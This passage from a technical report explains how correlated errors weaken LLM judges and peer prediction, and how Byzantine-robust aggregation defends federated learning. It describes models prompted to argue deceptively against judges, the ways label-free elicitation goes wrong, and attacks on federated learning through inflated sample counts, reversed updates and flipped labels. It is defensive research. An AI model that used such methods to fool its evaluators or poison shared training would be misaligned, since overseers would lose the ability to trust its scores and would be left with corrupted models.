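Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two chatbot replies was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

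To show what this costs, Hossain and colleagues calculate how many independent judges a group is worth:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten open-weight judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and the three leading models are worth about 1.4. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand judges with a correlation of 0.56 would be worth fewer than two. The formula describes how much independent evidence the votes contain, but it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

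Mixing strong and weak models adds more independence than mixing models from different companies. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open-weight models raised this to 3.8. But the small models were less accurate, and a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

### Cues that models share without conspiring

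Human raters have to notice a low-effort cue and settle on it, but language models trained on similar text may already share habits of wording, layout and reasoning. Because the score covers a whole reply, small gains in predicting its style can outweigh the gain from predicting its answer. If a source's phrasing raises the log-probability of each of 500 tokens by 0.01, the source gains 5 points, while raising the probability of the correct final answer from 25% to 100% gains it only 1.39. Both of the expert's prompts include examples of the target's writing, which should reduce this advantage but may not remove it.

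*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) tests a related method and points out the same gap in its guarantee. A language model, acting as overseer, judges whether two responses concern the same source document. The responses' score is the sum of the overseer's success rates on real and mismatched pairs, minus 1. If it recognises 85% of real pairs and 80% of mismatched ones, the score is 0.65.

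On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.70 to 0.77 at detecting problematic responses under attack, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for ordinary judges. But Robertson and Koyejo warn that the guarantee can fail if models add shared material that isn't useful. For example, if two models copied each document's title into their summaries, the summaries would be easy to match however bad they were.

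The pipeline can correct for a cue, but the designer has to know what the cue is. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) addresses human raters who copy a chatbot's answers. It extends correlated agreement by conditioning raters' scores on outside information, such as the chatbot's own answers. Suppose two raters always copy the chatbot. Among items that the chatbot labels yes, their answers match as often on unrelated items as on the same item, so their score is 0.

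### Looking for predictable labels within one model

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses mutual predictability with a single model and no peers. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on those labels.

The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises the overall score, and occasionally one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck. The score is

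α × (sum of the labels' log-probabilities) − (number of contradictions)

where each label's probability depends on all the other labels, and α sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction might be two different answers to a sum both labelled correct.

The method came close to training on correct labels, with accuracy of 77.0% compared with 78.1% at checking school maths, and 90.9% compared with 92.0% at spotting common misconceptions. At judging which chatbot reply was more helpful and harmless, it reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on human labels. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet this way. On average it matched one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

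This method has no separate contributors to reward, so it offers no guarantee about incentives. It needs the model to already have a clear idea of the concept the designer wants. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to guess that preference, and the method did no better than chance. Scoring labels only by predictability can also favour giving every example the same label. This nearly always happened on the chatbot replies when the check for contradictions was left out.

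A more worrying failure occurs when the model finds a clear but wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that use no labels or only labels from easier tasks. One was a less compute-intensive variant of Wen and colleagues' method, in which the model repeatedly labels examples using its own earlier labels as a guide. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to sort political statements by factual accuracy, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

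Combining several predictors, or adding labels from easier tasks, helped only partly. The methods were also about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on maths. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed in practice, because people use these methods when they have no labels to check against.

### A pilot on labelled questions

Before using peer prediction on unlabelled work, a designer can test it on about 800 questions from the real task whose answers are known:

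1. Split the questions into two halves, each with a similar mix of subjects, difficulty and rare cases.
2. Collect answers from the models that will take part, and from copies told to argue convincingly for a wrong answer.
3. On the first half, score the answers with several experts of different sizes and families. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert this way. Include an ordinary judge and, for short answers, a majority vote for comparison.
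4. For each subject, measure how often correct answers outscore incorrect ones and how often honest copies outscore deceptive ones. Repeat with one, two and three deceptive participants out of four.
5. Calculate the correlation between the participants' errors and the number of independent models they are worth.
6. Add a misleading cue to some prompts, such as a remark that an expert prefers one answer, and check whether the scores start to follow it.
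7. Fix the choice of expert and participants, and repeat the measurements on the second half.

With 400 questions in each half, a measured success rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a failure as bad as the 44.3% that Qiu and colleagues found. For a subject with only 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points, so the designer should label more questions in any subject that matters. At the rate Qiu and colleagues report, scoring 400 questions with two participants and one expert takes less than one GPU hour.

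The designer should use peer prediction only in subjects where it beats the judge on the second half and resists the added cue. In other subjects, random checks against trusted answers are a better use of the money, because they still work when every model makes the same mistake.

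## Limiting the damage from false scores with robust aggregation

Robust aggregation combines updates by a rule that limits how far a false report can move the result. This protects a pipeline from contributors that rewards and audits can't influence, such as intruders and broken sensors. It doesn't make contributors honest, and those that lie can still gain. Its guarantees usually hold only if the number of bad contributors stays below a limit, and a contributor that reports its own weight can get around that limit.

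### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose five clients send values of 1, 2, 3, 7 and 100 for one parameter of a model. The first four are honest and average 3.25, while the fifth is an attack. The plain average is 22.6, and the attacker can move it anywhere. Three standard rules prevent this:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately. Here it is 3.
- The trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest, where f is the number of Byzantine clients the server wants to tolerate. With f = 1, it averages 2, 3 and 7 to get 4.
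- Krum compares whole updates and returns the one with the lowest score. An update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients. Here that means two neighbours. The client that sent 2 scores 1 + 1 = 2, those that sent 1 and 3 score 5, and the attacker scores about 18,000, so Krum returns 2.

Whatever the attacker sends, the median stays between 2 and 3 and the trimmed mean between 2 and 4. Krum can return the attacker's update, but only if it is close to other updates.

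All three rules assume that fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine. If three of the five send 100, the median is 100, and the updates alone don't show which group is honest. The trimmed mean also fails if the server sets f too low. With f = 1, the trimmed mean of 1, 2, 3, 100 and 100 is 35.

Small networks can use fewer of these rules. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested them on real medical datasets from four to six institutions or regions. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 clients to tolerate f attackers, so four hospitals can't use it against even one. Bulyan, which uses Krum to select several updates and then trims them, needs 4f + 3, or seven clients for one attacker. With four hospitals and f = 1, the trimmed mean averages the two middle values, which makes it identical to the median.

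To sort values or measure distances, the server must also see each update, which secure aggregation prevents. *LiBRA* (2026) points out that secure aggregation still works with rules that need only sums. One such rule is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, which a server can compute through a series of secure averages.

### Bad clients and bad weight

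The basic versions of these rules count every client equally, regardless of how much data each one holds. A weighted median weights each client's value by its reported sample count. It sorts the values and takes the one at which the running total of weight reaches half. In the earlier example, nine honest clients reported 100 examples each and one dishonest client reported 10,000, which gave the dishonest client 92% of the weight. The weighted median is then whatever value that client sends.

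Portnoy and colleagues trace this failure to a confusion between two assumptions. The usual assumption is that Byzantine clients make up at most a share α of all clients, but weighted rules require that they hold at most a share α* of the total weight. When clients report their own counts, the first assumption doesn't imply the second, because a single client can claim any count.

A client can dominate a weighted rule without lying. In one of Malkani's datasets, one centre held 53.4% of the skin lesion images, so its update alone determined the weighted median. An attack by that centre reduced accuracy by 16.1 to 25.1 percentage points under weighted rules that depended on its share. Under rules that relied on client counts, the attack reduced accuracy by only 2.3 to 3.8 points, but the absence of the centre's honest data reduced it by another 7.5 to 10.4 points. Malkani separated the two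 losses by repeating the training without the centre.

### One attacker claiming 10 million examples

In the experiments mentioned earlier, Portnoy and colleagues used 422,615 sentences from Shakespeare and 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They split the images among 100 clients so that a few clients had thousands of images and most had very few.

The server combined the updates using the mean, the median or a trimmed mean that dropped 10% at each end. For each rule, it used the reported counts, ignored them or capped them. In one attack, the attacker sent back the negative of the server's model, which pushed the model towards zero. In another, used only for the digits, the attacker trained normally but changed each label y to 9 − y, so that a 2 became a 7.

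A single attacker claimed to hold 10 million examples. In the digits task, this gave it more than 99% of the total weight. When the server used the reported counts, accuracy fell below random guessing under the mean, the weighted median and the weighted trimmed mean.

Ignoring the counts prevented this but reduced accuracy when there were no attackers, especially with the median. When the counts were capped instead, training without attackers went about as well as with the true counts. With the median or the trimmed mean, training with capped counts also stayed stable under attack, even when 10% of clients were malicious and each claimed a million examples. The cap was less reliable with the plain mean, because it can leave attackers with up to half the weight and the mean has no other protection.

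### How the cap works

Truncation replaces every count above a cap U with U. The server chooses the largest U that keeps the α share of clients with the highest counts from holding more than α* of the total weight. The designer sets α to the largest share of clients that might be malicious, and α* to the share of bad weight that the aggregation rule can withstand.

In the ten-client example, suppose at most one client is malicious, so α is 10%. The nine honest clients have a total count of 900, and the liar's count becomes U. The condition is

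U/(900 + U) ≤ α*

With α* at 50%, the largest allowed cap is 900, which gives the liar exactly half the weight. With α* at 25%, it is 300, and the liar gets 300/1,200, or a quarter. A weighted median needs the bad weight to be strictly below half, so a server using one would have to set the cap at 899 or lower.

The limit on weight holds even if the reported counts are false, because it applies to whichever clients have the highest capped counts. But it depends on α being right. If the server allows for two malicious clients, the cap for α* = 50% falls from 900 to 700, because the liar and one other client must together hold no more than half the weight. Protecting against more attackers therefore requires a lower cap, which makes less use of the true differences in size. When α is unknown, Portnoy and colleagues suggest plotting the cap against α and choosing a compromise. They also prove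 that in a very large network, the server can use a random sample of the counts to set a cap that is safe with high probability.

### What the cap leaves unsolved

Truncation is not incentive compatible, because a client still gains by exaggerating up to the cap and faces no penalty for claiming more. In the ten-client case, a client with 100 examples should get 10% of the weight. It can get 25% under the lower cap by claiming 300 or more, and 50% under the higher cap by claiming 900 or more. If all ten clients claim 10,000, the cap doesn't change their weights, and the server can no longer tell large clients from small ones.

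Honest clients with a lot of data are also given less weight. If the tenth client really held 10,000 examples, its share would fall from 92% to 50% or 25%. The model would then fit the other nine clients' data more closely than a model trained on all the data pooled would.

This loss can be large. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Quantity-Aware Aggregation for Federated Learning*, tested truncation on datasets where the average client had about 20 examples, the largest had thousands, and a tenth of the clients were malicious. The table gives accuracy on a set of small colour photographs when attackers trained on wrong labels. The attackers claimed their average example count in the middle column and ten standard deviations more in the last column.

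| Method | Average count claimed | Inflated count claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median, using the counts | 62.2% | 29.3% |
| Trimmed mean, ignoring the counts | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| Trimmed mean, capping the counts | 47.5% | 45.6% |
| FedRA | 60.4% | 62.4% |

The cap made inflated claims almost harmless, but the server would have done slightly better by ignoring the counts. On handwritten digits and news articles, however, capping did better than ignoring the counts, but by less than three points.

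Yi and colleagues' method, FedRA, considers each client's update together with the number of samples the client claims. Updates from two large datasets of the same kind should be close to each other, because more data means less random error. FedRA therefore multiplies the distance between two updates by a factor that grows with both claimed counts, and removes the clients whose scaled distances are largest. A client that sends an unusual update is more likely to be removed if it claims a huge dataset than if it claims a small one.

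This helps against a client that inflates its count to strengthen a bad update. It helps less against a client that sends an ordinary update and just wants more weight, because that update may be close to the others. The convergence proof also requires every malicious claim to be smaller than the combined count of a group of small honest clients. In the ten-client example, this limit is 700, so the proof wouldn't cover a claim of 10,000.

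### Small shifts within honest variation

Limits on weight don't help much if attackers can move the result with normal-looking updates. Honest updates vary, and attackers can coordinate to send values at the edge of that variation.

Suppose honest clients' values for a parameter follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The attackers, who make up 40% of clients, all send −0.10. This is only one standard deviation below the honest mean, so no single value looks suspicious. But the median of all the values falls to about −0.09, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction. The plain average is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × (−0.10) = 0.02, which is too small but has the right sign.

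*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* tested an attack of this kind with 200 clients that had moderately different data. The task was to sort photographs into 100 classes, so random guessing gives 1% accuracy. Two of the methods in the table, centred clipping and learned weights, are described below.

| Method | 10% malicious | 20% malicious | 30% malicious | 40% malicious |
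|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 43.1% | 40.9% | 28.3% | 9.0% |
| Median | 35.4% | 14.5% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 42.4% | 30.5% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Krum | 27.7% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Centred clipping | 42.4% | 37.2% | 23.1% | 9.3% |
| Learned weights | 40.9% | 36.9% | 20.3% | 7.5% |

Plain averaging did best until 40% of the clients were malicious, when every method failed. But a server can't just go back to plain averaging, because it fell to 1.0% when 30% of clients sent reversed updates instead. Under that attack, the median reached 27.4% and learned weights reached 40.1%. A designer therefore has to test an aggregation rule against several attacks, including subtle ones.

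### Honest data that looks like an attack

Robust rules can also treat unusual honest clients as attackers. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) uses a simple construction to show that some of this error is unavoidable. Suppose seven of ten clients send 0 and the other three send 1. If the three are attackers, a rule that tolerates three attackers should return 0, because every honest client sent 0. But if everyone is honest, the right answer is the average, 0.3. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it can't give the right answer in both.

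If everyone is honest, returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.09, which is 43% of the variance among the updates (0.21). More generally, a rule that tolerates f attackers among n clients can have a squared error of at least f/(n − f) times that variance, even when nobody attacks. With ten clients, this bound is 11% of the variance for one assumed attacker and 67% for four. Assuming too many attackers can therefore reduce accuracy, and the loss is largest when honest clients differ most.

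Longer training doesn't remove this error. In *Bant*, a 2026 paper on a different defence, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues prove a bound on error that includes a fixed term for differences among honest clients, and they note that this term is unavoidable when some clients are Byzantine. The analysis in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* likewise finds that larger training batches reduce the error from random sampling but not the error from differences between clients.

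Robust aggregation hurts whichever honest client is most unusual. In Malkani's heart disease data, robust rules discounted the Swiss hospital, which was also the smallest, with 6% of the patients. In the breast cancer and skin lesion data, the discounted clients tended to be the larger ones. So a designer can't assume that giving every client one vote protects small clients.

One proposed remedy is to average clients' updates in small random groups before applying the robust rule. The group averages differ less from one another than the individual updates do, so honest clients are less likely to look like outliers. But one attacker can spoil its whole group's average, so the number of groups must be more than twice the number of attackers. Four hospitals in pairs make only two groups, too few to withstand one attacker.

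### Centred clipping and momentum

Sai Praneeth Karimireddy, Lie He and Martin Jaggi introduced centred clipping in 2021. The server chooses a reference point, such as the previous round's result, and moves any update beyond a set distance from it back to that distance. It then averages all the updates.

In the five-client example, suppose the reference point is 2 and the limit is 3. The clients' values differ from the reference by −1, 0, 1, 5 and 98, and clipping reduces the last two differences to 3. Adding the average clipped difference, 1.2, to the reference gives 3.2, close to the honest average of 3.25. The attacker can move the result by at most 3/5 = 0.6 in either direction. But if clients' reported counts determined their weights, a client with 92% of the weight could move it by 2.76. Malkani found that the weighted version collapsed when the attacker was the centre with 53.4% of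 the images.

The 2021 method also uses momentum, meaning each client sends a running average of its recent gradients. Random errors partly cancel from round to round, while a constant push in one direction doesn't. If each new gradient gets 10% of the weight in the running average and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the errors falls to about 23% of its original size. This leaves attackers much less variation among honest clients to hide in. Momentum doesn't remove lasting differences between clients' data, so a hospital with unusual data still stands out.

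### Learning the weights

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* presents FedLAW, a method that learns the clients' weights along with the model. The server makes a trial update using the current weights and sends the resulting model to the clients, which return new gradients and losses. A client's weight rises if its original update points in the same direction as the group's new gradients, and falls if it reports a high loss. The server then keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring clients and caps the weight of each.

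FedLAW doesn't use sample counts, so clients gain nothing by inflating them, but it does rely on losses that clients report. The cap alone wouldn't stop a large group of clients from lying about their losses. Suppose the server has 200 clients and sets its limits to exclude 80, so the other 120 each get a weight of 1/120. If 80 attackers avoided exclusion by reporting low losses, they would hold two-thirds of the weight. The defense therefore has to rely mainly on comparing gradients. In the earlier test with nearly reversed updates, attackers who claimed losses up to one standard deviation below the honest average only delayed their exclusion from about round 22 to round 28.

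When 40% of clients were attackers with wrong labels, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy on a set of photographs in ten classes, while the best competing method reached 62.2%. When attackers reversed their updates and the data was more varied, FedLAW reached 59.4% and the best competing method reached 56.2%.

FedLAW needs two exchanges with the clients for each update. The paper finds that the weights usually settle within 20 rounds, so the server can stop updating them after that to save communication. But an attacker could then behave well for 20 rounds and attack later, so the server would still need to update the weights occasionally.

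### When most clients are dishonest

An honest majority is hard to ensure if anyone can join, because one attacker can register many false identities and inflate the number of clients as easily as a sample count. A server that can't rely on an honest majority can use list-decodable learning, which keeps a short list of candidate models instead of one and guarantees that at least one of them will be good.

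In 2025, Liu, Shan and colleagues, in *LiD-FL*, applied this idea to federated learning. Each round has four steps:

1. The server picks a model from its list at random and sends it to a randomly chosen client.
2. The client trains the model, and the server adds the result to the list.
3. Every client votes for one model. Honest clients test all the models on their own data and choose the one with the lowest loss.
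4. The server removes the model with the fewest votes.

The list has to be long enough for the honest clients' votes to keep a good model on it. If 40% of clients are honest, a list of two models is enough, because the new model makes three and a model with 40% of the votes can't come last among three. If only 20% are honest, the server needs a list of five. Each client has one vote, so a client can't gain influence by claiming to have more data.

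Liu and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten characters with 35 clients, 60% of them Byzantine. With a small neural network, the best model on the final list reached 71% to 73% accuracy under six types of attack. Four other methods, including the median and plain averaging, stayed at or below 33%, except that one of them, a rule that limits the size of updates, reached 78% under a random-noise attack.

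The method has three main limits. The server needs to know a lower bound on the share of honest clients, and the proof assumes that all clients have similar data. Someone also has to choose a model from the final list. A hospital can do this by testing each model on its own patients' data, but a server that needs one model for everyone would need trusted data.

If the server has trusted data, it can use that data during training instead. Molodtsov and colleagues base each client's weight on how much its update lowers the loss in a server-side test like the one described earlier. If three updates change the loss by −0.3, −0.1 and +0.2, their shares for that round are 75%, 25% and 0%. The server blends these shares with the previous weights so that one unlucky round doesn't exclude an honest client. The method needs only one honest client, but in theory, training slows in proportion to the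 ratio of all clients to honest ones.

### Honesty among competitors

Many contributors are self-interested rather than malicious, which changes both the attack and the remedy. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies companies that train a model together while competing for the same customers. Each company wants a good model for itself and bad ones for its rivals.

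In the simplest version, each company reports the average of its own data and the server averages the reports. Suppose there are four companies and each honest report has an error variance of 1. If all are honest, the shared average has an error variance of 0.25, so everyone benefits. If one company adds random noise with a variance of 16 to its report, its rivals' error variance rises to 0.25 + 16/16 = 1.25, which is worse than the 1 they would get from their own data alone. But the company knows what noise it added, so it can subtract the effect from the shared average and still get 0.25.

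Adding noise has no downside for the company, so it gains by adding as much as it can. If all four companies do this, the shared average becomes useless and each has to rely on its own data. A median wouldn't help, because there may be no honest majority.

Unlike an intruder, these companies respond to money. Dorner and colleagues propose payments, inspired by peer prediction, that penalise cheating and cancel out on average when everyone is honest. For example, the server could charge each company c times the squared distance between its report and the average of the other three, and share that charge equally among those three. If all four were honest, each would break even on average. The company that added noise would lose about 14.2c in net payments. If it values the damage to its rivals at 1, adding noise stops being worthwhile once c exceeds about 0.07.

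Dorner and colleagues also describe a version without money for this simple task, in which the server sends less accurate results to companies that it suspects of cheating. They tested the payments for training full models on handwritten characters and Twitter posts, and found that the payments can make honesty worthwhile there too. However, their model assumes that every company holds the same amount of data, so it doesn't cover companies that inflate their sample counts.

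Payments don't replace robust aggregation if a company might be malicious. In the example, a company that doesn't care about money could report 1,000 when the honest reports are near zero. Each honest company's report would then be about 333 away from the average of the other three, so it would face a huge charge. If the malicious company refused to pay its own charge, the honest ones would bear the cost. Measuring each report's distance from the median of the other three would limit this damage.
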